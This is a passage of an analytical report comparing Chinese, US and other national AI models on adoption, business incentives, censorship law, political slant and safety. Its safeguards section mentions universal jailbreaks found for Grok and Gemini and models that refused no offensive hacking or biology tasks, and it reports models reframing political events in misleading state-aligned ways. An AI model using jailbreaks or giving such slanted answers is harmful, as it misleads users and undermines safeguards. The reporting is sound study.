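- tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models

The best Chinese open model overtook the best US one in quality in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Its lead since then has been fairly small. Usage shifted toward Chinese open models later, but by much more.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
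|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, China | 97 million (March 2025) | 1.15 billion (March 2026) |
| Total downloads, US | 177 million (March 2025) | 723 million (March 2026) |
| Chinese share of newly adapted models | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
| Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 2.8% (late 2024) | 72.7% (January 2026) |

Lambert and Brand explain that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because people choosing an open model tend to pick the best one. The comparison excludes closed models, so a 72.7% share doesn't mean that Chinese models do most of the world's AI work.

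Downloads are a crude measure because a program that fetches the same small model every night adds to the count each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million people adds only one. Lambert also campaigns for more US investment in open models, and a big Chinese lead supports that campaign. But the adapted models and the OpenRouter data show the same change, and their flaws are different from those of download counts.

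The Chinese lead in downloads comes almost entirely from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. All other Chinese models together have about 210 million, less than a third of the US total. Most of Qwen's popularity comes from small models that run on ordinary computers. Among the largest models, those with over 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

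To compare models of different sizes and ages fairly, Lambert and Brand also calculate

relative adoption = D / C

Here D is a model's downloads a given number of days after release, and C is the tenth-highest download count for a model of similar size at the same age. A score above 1 puts the model in the top ten of its class. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20 after 30 days, as did OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b after 180 days. A US open model can still find users, although gpt-oss-120b had little competition at its size, since the next most popular model in its class was a European one from 2024.

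### Is openness a Chinese trait or a follower's strategy?

Two years earlier, the same data would have suggested that openness was characteristic of American companies. Meta's Llama models were then the standard choice, and before them the most popular open models came from Mistral, in France. Lambert notes that researchers in both the US and China used to experiment on Llama and now use Qwen.

Meta published Llama's weights when it was behind OpenAI and could rely on advertising for income. By October 2026, it was charging for access to its new model, Muse Wonder, at twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's rates. US companies still publish weights when doing so benefits them and risks little. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and sells the chips that run them. Amazon, which rents out more computers than any other cloud company, published Ergo, the strongest US open-weight model at the end of 2026. OpenAI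 and Google keep their best models closed and publish smaller ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls Google's Gemma 4 "a wild success" and expects US open models to start regaining users in early 2027.

Some Chinese companies also don't release the weights of their best models. ByteDance has long sold its strongest Doubao models only as a service. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that open models would fall further behind, but the company released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, though Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that smaller versions will be open.

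According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Alibaba first published the weights of a Max model in August 2026, with Qwen3.8-Max. The closed release three months later was therefore a return to its usual practice, and Stan is only partly right to describe it as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Since most downloads are of small models, keeping the flagship closed may hardly affect China's lead in the ATOM data.

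Whether a company is ahead or behind does not fully explain whether it opens its models, because on that basis Moonshot should have closed its model rather than Alibaba. Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks that PyTorchKR counts in Alibaba's announcement. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, it scored 48.5, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, as promised, even though the model had scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on one major index.

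Alibaba's other businesses may explain its choice to sell a closed model better than its rank does. It can sell the model through its cloud service and office software, and it needs to reduce its lab's losses. Moonshot has neither a large cloud nor many foreign corporate customers, so it needs the attention that a free model brings. Amazon doesn't fit this explanation, because it also has a cloud and still published Ergo. But it can earn money from renting out computers whichever model a customer prefers.

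The best evidence that Chinese companies share a distinctive trait is how many of them keep publishing their work. In October 2026 alone, MiniMax and StepFun released open models, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models efficiently for many users. Moonshot had also released some of its internal software with K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Giving away such tools lets rivals cut costs, and few US labs do it. Lambert thinks this deliberate sharing helps Chinese companies adopt each other's discoveries faster, while US labs learn each other's secrets through gossip.

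Liang also has principled reasons for openness. He said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not go closed. In 2026, he told investors that AI might eventually make up a tenth of the world economy, which he considered too much for any company to keep to itself. He also told them that restraint makes it easier to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human abilities. 孔 reports that Liang expects openness to help the business too. DeepSeek kept releasing its work while investors were competing to put money in, which supports what he says. But this is one founder's view, and it may be harder to maintain once DeepSeek has public shareholders.

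Competition probably keeps the others open. A startup that closed its model would be charging for something that several rivals offer free, and customers can switch quickly. On OpenRouter, Xiaomi went from nothing to 27% of open-model use within about a month of releasing one model. China's openness therefore looks more like a result of competition among many followers than a national principle, though DeepSeek is a partial exception.

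### Do the incentives change the models themselves?

Incentives have affected the range of model sizes differently at each company. Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 66 models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, because small models attract developers who may later become cloud customers. Moonshot has focused on a few enormous models, which most customers can't run without a hosting company. Meta and Google have also published families of small models, for much the same reason as Alibaba.

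Low prices are more typical of Chinese companies. Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new machines pay for themselves in ten months. He chose not to double the price, though he believed that doing so would reduce use only slightly and nearly double revenue. DeepSeek once set a high price because it feared too much demand, then cut it to a quarter of that, which pleased the staff.

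Moonshot is less generous. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, but *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) notes that it is about the same as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet. K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 64%, so a customer with programming work could get similar quality at a similar price from either country. The closed Qwen4-Max is cheaper than the open K3.1 Pro, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

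Price pressure seems to influence design. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, but uses 71 billion of them for each token instead of 95 billion. It also needs fewer tokens per task. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. But a chip shortage would encourage the same changes, as would any company's desire for a better profit margin.

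Chinese companies have moved closer to US ones in what they train their models to do. 晚点LatePost finds that Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek are all concentrating on coding and agents, the market that made Anthropic rich. The changes between K3 and K3.1 Pro show how far a company can push a model towards this work in three months.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, programming work | 13% | 67% |
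| AutomationBench-AA, business software | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt, research physics | 23% | 25% |

K3.1 Pro's gains are largest in work that businesses pay for, and it remains weaker in science. In Moonshot's own comparison on scientific computing tasks, it scored 38, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68. As with K3, the gaps probably have more to do with Moonshot's commercial focus than with its being a Chinese company.

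The idea that Chinese companies care about everyday use while US companies want to automate research fits Alibaba better than DeepSeek. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max as a colleague for office work and spends heavily on its consumer app. Liang says DeepSeek builds models mainly for its own AGI research, so that they can help improve their successors. The leading US labs have the same ambition. Jiang reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek had no interest in anything that didn't make its models more intelligent. DeepSeek doesn't sell subscriptions to the public.

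Publishing weights may eventually affect what a model is good at, because the developer learns less about how people use it. Interconnects argues that training increasingly depends on information about how people use agents in real work. Anthropic and OpenAI can learn from the tasks that customers bring to their coding tools, whereas Moonshot learns little when a US company runs Kimi on its own machines. DeepSeek is trying to recover some of this information through a paid search service, whose queries can help train later models. Interconnects already finds closed models more reliable than open ones with similar scores, especially for people whose work keeps changing, and expects the closed models' advantage in such work to grow.

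## Do different laws and values make models behave differently?

Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics more often than US models do, and when they answer, they more often repeat the government's account. A time lag can't explain the refusals, because even the US models of 2023 hardly ever refused such questions. China's laws for AI companies are the obvious explanation, but they can't be the only cause, because US models also become friendlier to the Chinese government when people write to them in Chinese.

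### What Chinese law requires

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023. They require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. They also ban content that many countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, report it and correct the model through further training, so the rules affect the model itself as well as any filter in front of it.

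The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. An April 2023 draft would have required providers in general to apply for a security assessment before launch. The final version requires one only for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people (Library of Congress, 2023).

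Companies file their algorithm with China's national internet regulator and their service with the regulator's provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), writing for a law firm in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An app that only calls a registered model needs just a local registration. By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

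The Standardization Administration of China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turns these principles into numbers that officials can use when reviewing filings.

| Stage | What the standard asks for |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | No source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Preparing training data | Filtering of all data before training |
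| Blocking | A library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly |
| Testing answers | At least 90% of sampled answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Testing refusals | At least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer |

The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A company can't pass by teaching its model to avoid politics altogether, so it has a reason to teach the model acceptable answers.

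Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts in its *Translation Snapshot* (2025) that companies in a hurry to release models will follow it closely. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) provides some evidence of enforcement. It describes official audits of models' answers to political questions and quotes the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign in which companies improved their blocking of sensitive political content.

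### Refusing to answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five US models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered protests, dissidents, Taiwan, ethnic minorities and other subjects on which the Chinese government suppresses information or promotes an official view.

When the researchers asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%. ChatGLM, an early relative of Z.ai's GLM models, refused 10%, and no US model refused more than 2.8%. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the US models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

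When Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused far less often, which brought them closer to the US models. If weaker technology or different customers explained the Chinese models' extra refusals, we would expect them to refuse harmless questions too.

The timing also fits a legal cause. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one of the four that dated from before the Measures took effect. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its fewer refusals equally well, and they don't claim to have shown that the law caused the refusals.

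The study describes the early years better than the present. Three of its four Chinese models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June of that year, according to their supporting material. They also counted refusals by searching short answers for typical phrases, a method that can't detect long, misleading answers.

### From refusing to reframing

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) looked for such misleading answers in nine small open-weight models that can read images. Seven were Chinese, and the other two came from Meta and the French company Mistral. The researchers gave the models 200 pictures connected with Chinese politics and asked, in Chinese and in English, what each one showed. In further tests, they blurred or simplified some images, or named the subject in text without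 a picture.

Claude Opus 4.7 then judged all 21,708 answers. It recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", where an answer advances the government's official account. One model, for example, described a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade".

| Models | State-aligned answers, asked in Chinese | State-aligned answers, asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 18.7% | 7.1% |
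| Meta's and Mistral's models | 6.4% | 1.6% |

The gap between Chinese and other models is less certain than the table suggests. Averaged over both languages, Chinese models gave such answers 3.2 times as often as other models when Claude judged the answers, but only 1.6 times as often when GPT-5.5 did. The difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

The models' ages also matter. Meta's and Mistral's models date from September 2024, while several of the Chinese models are at least a year newer. The oldest Qwen model in the study, from August 2024, gave state-aligned answers in 4.8% of trials, barely above the 4.0% average for Meta and Mistral. Much of the gap therefore comes from newer Chinese models, and the study had no newer Western models to compare them with.

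The change across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen is the most striking result:

| Model | Release | Refusals | State-aligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Qwen's lower refusal rate does not by itself show that the model has become more open. Users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but they may not notice when a fluent answer leaves out or renames the main event.

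Yang and colleagues think changes in post-training are a likely cause, which would fit a standard that calls for models to answer most political questions. Longer answers could also explain the change, since the typical answer grew from roughly 200 to 800 characters, leaving more room for an official phrase. Newer models may recognise more of the people and events in the pictures, and a model can't reframe an event that it doesn't recognise. The models gave state-aligned answers 36.5% of the time when the researchers named a subject in text, compared with 9.8% when the researchers showed only its picture. Four models from one company can't establish a trend for all of China.

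The rates are probably too low, because each AI judge missed more than half of the state-aligned answers that a majority of three human experts identified. But the experts often disagreed about framing, so no one has a precise figure.

### How the language of the question matters

Meta's and Mistral's models gave state-aligned answers to 6.4% of Chinese questions, almost the same as the Chinese models' 7.1% for English questions. Yang and colleagues separated the two influences with this equation:

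log-odds of a state-aligned answer = α + γ × (Chinese question) + δ × (Chinese maker) + τ

The two terms in brackets equal 1 if true and 0 if false. α is a baseline, and τ adjusts for the type of task. The estimate of γ means asking in Chinese multiplies the odds by about 3.7. The effect was similar for Chinese and non-Chinese models.

Comparing models that were asked in different languages can mix the effect of a model's origin with the effect of the language. Chinese models asked in Chinese gave nearly twelve times as many state-aligned answers as the other models asked in English. When both groups were asked in the same language, the ratio was only about three in Chinese and four in English.

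A model's parameters and the law that applies to its maker stay the same when a user switches language. Yet Meta's model answers differently in Chinese. China's rules can't explain this, since Meta doesn't train its models to satisfy the Chinese regulator. The likely explanation is the models' training text.

Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence from training data to answers in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages from Chinese state media. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) contained long matching passages, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions, the share reached 24%. Most of the matching documents came from sites other than known government and news sites,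 so a developer couldn't remove them just by blocking official websites.

The researchers then took Llama 2, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and continued pretraining separate versions on news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news about similar events, or ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave every version the same kind of English post-training. Almost 80% of the time, the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered Chinese questions more favourably to the government than the original model did. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect. This makes state scripting, and not just the Chinese language, a plausible cause.

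Commercial US models show the same pattern. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages and had nine research assistants compare the answers without knowing which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For other questions, they did so about 50% of the time, as expected by chance. When an AI judged answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus, the figures for China were 84% and 88%. Across 37 other countries, the models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its country's own language if the country had little press freedom. These percentages don't measure how much more favourable the answers were, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't reveal their training data.

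The Chinese state influences models through its rules for companies and through the text it puts on the internet. The effects of the two are hard to separate, partly because Chinese companies probably also train on more Chinese text than US companies do. Patterns in refusals suggest that the rules matter more there. Pan and Xu found that the language of a question affected refusals much less than the country of the model's maker did. In the study of image models, refusals were slightly more common in English.

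### Border communities

*Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, October 2026) found both influences in a less obviously political subject. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 about nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Hani, called Akha in Thailand. They found that 10% of GPT's answers in English and 63% of DeepSeek's in Chinese reduced a people to a minority within one country.

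Those two figures come from tests that differed in both language and maker. The other two combinations, GPT in Chinese and DeepSeek in English, averaged about 29%. One type of answer does seem to depend on the maker. DeepSeek replaced cultural content with the language of state minority policy 14 times, and GPT never did. When the researchers repeated the work with Gemini, Claude and Qwen, only Qwen did this.

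Missing knowledge explains little of the problem. Sun and colleagues also asked the models separate yes-or-no questions about the cross-border ties. On a scale from 4 to 12, the longer answers scored 8.50 when the model had confirmed the relevant fact and 8.35 when it hadn't. One model confirmed that the Hani and Akha share a culture, but denied any link when asked to describe that culture. The study can't show whether the models learned to answer this way in pretraining or post-training.

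### Political slant in US models

US models have political leanings too, although no US law requires them. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models from several countries, and most came out left of centre. Five models without chat training showed no such lean, but their answers were too incoherent to prove that post-training causes it. Rozado also moved a model to different political positions by fine-tuning it on modest amounts of political text.

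Models from the same country also differ from one another. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) measured how favourably 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The results varied between models from China, Russia, Arabic countries and the West, but US models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values. Chinese models fell into two groups, one aimed at users in China and the other at an international market.

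Companies sometimes cause such differences directly. Waight and colleagues note that xAI admitted a change to Grok's software had steered the chatbot towards a political topic. US models can therefore be biased too, and the important contrast with China is legal. A US company can change its model's slant or offer an alternative to a rival's, while a company serving the Chinese public can't legally offer a model that freely criticises the political system.

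### Safeguards against hacking and biological misuse

China's strict rules on political content don't make its models strict about everything. The 31 risks listed in the national standard don't explicitly include cyberattacks or biological weapons, though a general item on illegal content could cover them. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

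Tests of two leading models fit that description. In July, Kimi K3 attempted the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI set it, despite its safeguards. The US models ran without their outer safeguards, so the results don't allow a comparison between the two countries' models. The Next Web reports that in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

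Not every US model meets Claude's high standard, however. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects. Still, an attacker has to find a jailbreak, and the company can then block it, whereas GLM-5.2 showed no resistance in SaferAI's test.

Some of this difference arises because GLM-5.2 is open-weight. Anthropic can monitor requests on its own servers, but Z.ai can't protect a copy of GLM-5.2 that someone else runs. A better test of a national difference would compare GLM-5.2 with a US open-weight model of similar ability. Refusals also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach.

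Moonshot used a different kind of safeguard for Kimi K3.1 Pro when it removed attack material from the model's training. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had not set out to build a hacking model. The model's hacking ability grew as Moonshot expanded post-training, and the company traced it to security material in the later training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept general programming work.

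To measure the effect, Moonshot tested whether versions trained with and without this material could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model had three attempts to take control of the program. The success rate fell from 90.5% to 81%, so the model failed twice as often but could still exploit most of the flaws. Maier points out that few developers publish such a comparison, and that outsiders can't check this one because Moonshot ran it on its own private test.

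Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro's weights partly on the grounds that the model lagged behind others. The company said it didn't want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot caught up with US companies, it would have to remove much more of its model's hacking ability or delay releasing the weights to follow the same principle. A small lag can therefore affect how a company handles safety.

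### How deep do the differences go?

Yang and colleagues tested downloaded models, which don't include any filter a company might use on its website to block political answers. The behaviour they found was therefore in the weights. They also cite *R1dacted*, a 2025 study that found censorship in the weights of DeepSeek's R1.

Post-training can put refusals into a model's weights, and further post-training can remove many of them. In February 2025, the US search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model answered questions on these topics and reasoned as well as R1. But a developer known as xlr8harder found that R1 1776 still refused many requests written in Chinese.

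This kind of retraining works best if the model already knows the facts. In 2026, Helena Casademunt and colleagues studied Qwen3 models that often made false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly. Training them on general examples of honesty made truthful answers more common. The models had evidently learned some of the censored facts in pretraining, and post-training had taught them not to share those facts.

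A model can also lack the relevant knowledge. China's standard calls for companies to remove illegal material before training, and decades of censorship have already removed much of it from the Chinese internet. The model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist might have made this up because it had never learned who he was. In the study of border communities, GPT-5.1 answered 91% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and DeepSeek 69%. Some of DeepSeek's errors may therefore come from missing knowledge, although it also answered repeated questions less consistently.

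Slanted framing is probably harder to remove than refusals. The slant that Llama 2 picked up from Chinese state media survived ordinary English post-training. A developer can teach a model to stop refusing by using examples of the questions it refuses, but a slant can appear in any answer about China, including answers nobody thought to test. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to correct the slant, but a company that serves the public in mainland China would break the law if it did so too thoroughly.

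## Do models from other countries follow the same pattern?

Chinese AI companies face limits on chips, strict rules on political content and a crowded home market. Companies elsewhere share only some of these conditions, so comparing them helps show which conditions matter. The most useful comparison is with the French company Mistral. It can buy any chip that Nvidia sells, and Chinese rules don't shape its models, yet it also trails the US companies and, since early 2025, has trailed the Chinese ones.

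### Mistral's lag since 2024

Epoch AI has scored several Mistral models on its capability scale (ECI). Each lag below starts from the first US model with an equal or higher score.

| Mistral model | Release | ECI (range) | First US model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | February 2024 | 120.9 (109.5–124.1) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 11.5 months |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 128.3 (121.5–130.7) | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2.4 months |
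| Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.9 (124.9–136.5) | o1-preview, September 2024 | 7.8 months |

These figures are less exact than they look. Medium 3 scored about the same as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.1), which was six and a half months older, but OpenAI's o1-preview had already passed both scores that September. The error range of Medium 3's score makes a much bigger difference. If its true score was at the top of the range, Medium 3 was less than five months behind, but if it was at the bottom, Medium 3 was no better than the original GPT-4, which was then almost 26 months old.

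Large 2's lag depends on the date it is counted from. It is about five months if counted from February 2024, when Google announced the higher-scoring Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even so, Mistral was probably as close to the frontier that summer as any Chinese company. Large 2 scored three points higher than Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released the month before.

That had changed by the time of Medium 3. DeepSeek's R1, released more than three months earlier, scored 139.3, and the bottom of its range was above the top of Medium 3's. Developers also moved away from European models, which Lambert and Brand found were the basis for 58% of newly adapted open models in January 2024 but only 4% in February 2026.

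### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of its latest flagship, Large 4, on October 6, 2026, and published the weights on October 29. It trained the model from scratch in its own European data centres and sells it as "sovereign AI", which customers can run on their own machines and under their own rules. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the target market as businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. They had some reason to worry, since the US government had frozen Anthropic's top models that June.

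The Mistral Large 4 preview scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, ranking 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). That made it the best model from outside the US and China, but it trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Downing's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026).

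Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched 82 days before the Large 4 preview, scored 44. K3 was already more than a month behind US models on that index at launch, so Large 4 was at least about four months behind them.

Like the Chinese models, Large 4 did worse when the tests became harder and less public. Its preview fell from 38 to 25 on the new version of the index at the end of October, and the released model scores 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a machine-written summary of French reporting, adds that twelve open-weight models lost 12 to 16 points while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Since a French model had the same problem, weakness on unfamiliar tests seems common among followers rather than specific to Chinese companies.

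Large 4 does better at coding. When Mistral published the weights, it called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, partly because the model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one point ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Six days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored 67%.

Mistral's most impressive result is in security. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then patching it. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. As Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, the test therefore partly measures refusal policy.

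### Other national programmes

Governments and companies elsewhere have a wide range of aims. The aims in this table come mostly from Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*.

| Country | Model | Purpose | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Apertus | A public model that anyone can inspect | From scratch |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon | Reasoning, small devices and regional use | From scratch |
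| South Korea | HyperCLOVA X | The Korean market, with customers' own data | Naver's own model, with an Alibaba part in one version |
| Japan | PLaMo | Finance, healthcare and manufacturing | From scratch |
| Japan | Fugu Ultra | Top performance by combining other companies' models | US models |

By a rough estimate, Apertus was about two and a half years behind the frontier when it was released in September 2025. Its developers reported general-knowledge results close to those of Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which scores slightly below the original GPT-4 on Epoch's scale. The estimate is based on a few older tests, but no plausible correction would reduce the lag to a few months.

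Developers in several countries have built on foreign models to save money. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. That base was already a year old, and later training can add skills but can't provide everything a newer base would. The Japanese company Rakuten and the Indian startup Sarvam built early models on models from Mistral. Among adapted models of all kinds, the share built on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand.

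Some programmes later switched to their own base models. The second version of K2 Think uses a model trained in the Emirates, and Sarvam released models trained from scratch in February 2026. South Korea's government made independence a condition of support, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver from its national programme because Naver's entry used a ready-made Qwen component to process images.

Sakana AI took the opposite approach with Fugu Ultra, which it says can match Anthropic's Mythos by using US companies' models as interchangeable parts. Such a system could stay close to the frontier without a large training run, but only while US companies keep selling access to their models. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how far Japan trails the US in building models.

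### Do local models know more about home?

A national model might still be better than a US one at answering questions about its own country. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages to see whether local knowledge is easier for them to access in the local language or in English.

Each model answered two kinds of multiple-choice questions in both English and the local language. One kind needed no local knowledge, and the other concerned a particular country's history, law or customs. Native speakers chose the cultural questions and checked the translations.

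The researchers estimated each model's ability (θ) with the same simple form of item response theory that CAISI uses, then calculated three differences:

GlobalGap = θ(general, local language) − θ(general, English)

LocalGap = θ(cultural, local language) − θ(cultural, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how well a model handles the language itself. It was negative for almost every combination of model and language, meaning models did better in English. LocalGap reflects both language skill and access to local knowledge, so the researchers subtracted GlobalGap to isolate the knowledge. The result was positive in 98% of cases. Models can often access more knowledge about a country in its own language, but their weaker skill in that language hides this.

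The advantage was usually larger for models made in the region:

| Models' home and test language | LocalGap, home models | LocalGap, other models | KnowledgeGap, home models | KnowledgeGap, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Chinese (6 models) | +1.07 | +0.28 | +1.44 | +0.74 |
| UAE, Arabic (2 models) | +0.82 | −0.12 | +1.25 | +0.65 |
| France, French (3 models) | +0.70 | +0.38 | +1.05 | +0.75 |
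| Europe, four languages (2 models) | +0.23 | +0.05 | +0.64 | +0.64 |

If a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question about China in English, asking it in Chinese raises that chance to 74% for the average Chinese model and 57% for the average foreign model. The French and Emirati models show the same pattern, so a home advantage isn't specific to China. The models made for Europe as a whole had no extra KnowledgeGap, perhaps because their training is divided among many languages.

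These results don't show that a French model knows more about France than GPT-5.4 does. Each gap compares a model's answers in the local language with its own answers in English, so a model that knows little in either language can still have a large gap. The groups are also very small, and the leading US models answered most cultural questions better in the local language too.

Adapting a foreign model had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested five models that developers had retrained for Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five answered cultural questions better in the local language than in English. But only the Greek and Polish models had a larger KnowledgeGap than general-purpose models. The gap was slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic models, which suggests that their extra training improved their command of the language more than their access to local knowledge. Adapting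 a foreign model may not be enough for a country that wants deep local knowledge, though five models are too few to be sure.

### Different models, or smaller and later ones?

Mistral's models are similar in design to US and Chinese ones. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. Those figures are almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's, and Large 3 also uses DeepSeek's compressed attention. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. Like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it sends each token to four of 128 experts, but it also has one expert that is always active.

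Mistral's business terms have also changed in the same direction as Moonshot's. Large 3 had a standard open-source licence, but Maier reports that companies offering Large 4 as a service need a separate agreement with Mistral. Small companies with expensive models seem as likely to adopt such terms in France as in China.

Models' behavior also doesn't divide neatly by country. In Mistral's own tests, the French company's Large 4 refused 97% of malicious hacking requests, while the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 94% and 51%, respectively.

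Apertus is more plausibly a different kind of model. A group of Swiss public institutions developed it and released the weights, training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes this release without naming the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. The Swiss developers also left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text. They made these choices to serve the public and respect data rights, so the differences would remain even if Apertus caught up with OpenAI's models.

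Most of the other programmes produce smaller or later versions of familiar models and add a local language, local customers or control over where the data goes. Those additions can matter a great deal to a bank or a ministry, but most don't require a new kind of model.

### What the lags suggest about chips and money

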